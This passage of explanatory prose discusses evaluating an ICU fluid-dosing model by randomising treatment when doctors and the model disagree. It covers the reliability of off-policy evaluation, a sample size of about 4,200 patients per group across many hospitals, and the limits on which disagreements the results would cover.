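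The experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues suggests that doctors would often have two treatments to choose between. In each of the six cases, the panel rated at least three treatments as somewhat likely to help. Without advice, doctors chose an average of nearly eight different treatments per case. Some of those choices were probably poor, but a group of specialists could exclude them by agreeing in advance on the acceptable range.

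Randomisation would also make off-policy evaluation more reliable. Researchers usually have to estimate how likely doctors were to choose each treatment, but here the computer would have set that probability.

One intensive care unit could not do this alone. In the earlier imaginary trial, 39% of patients died when doctors followed the fluid model and 42% when they chose the doses themselves. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of significance, researchers would need about 4,200 patients in each group. Many hospitals would have to take part, using the same version of the model and the same rules about which disagreements to randomise.

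The results would apply only to disagreements in which the doctor was willing to have the treatment chosen at random. They would not cover the version of the woman's case with the full bag of fluid, because her doctor had a clear reason to reject the advice. They could cover the version in which the doctor felt only unease, if the doctor accepted that either treatment might be right.
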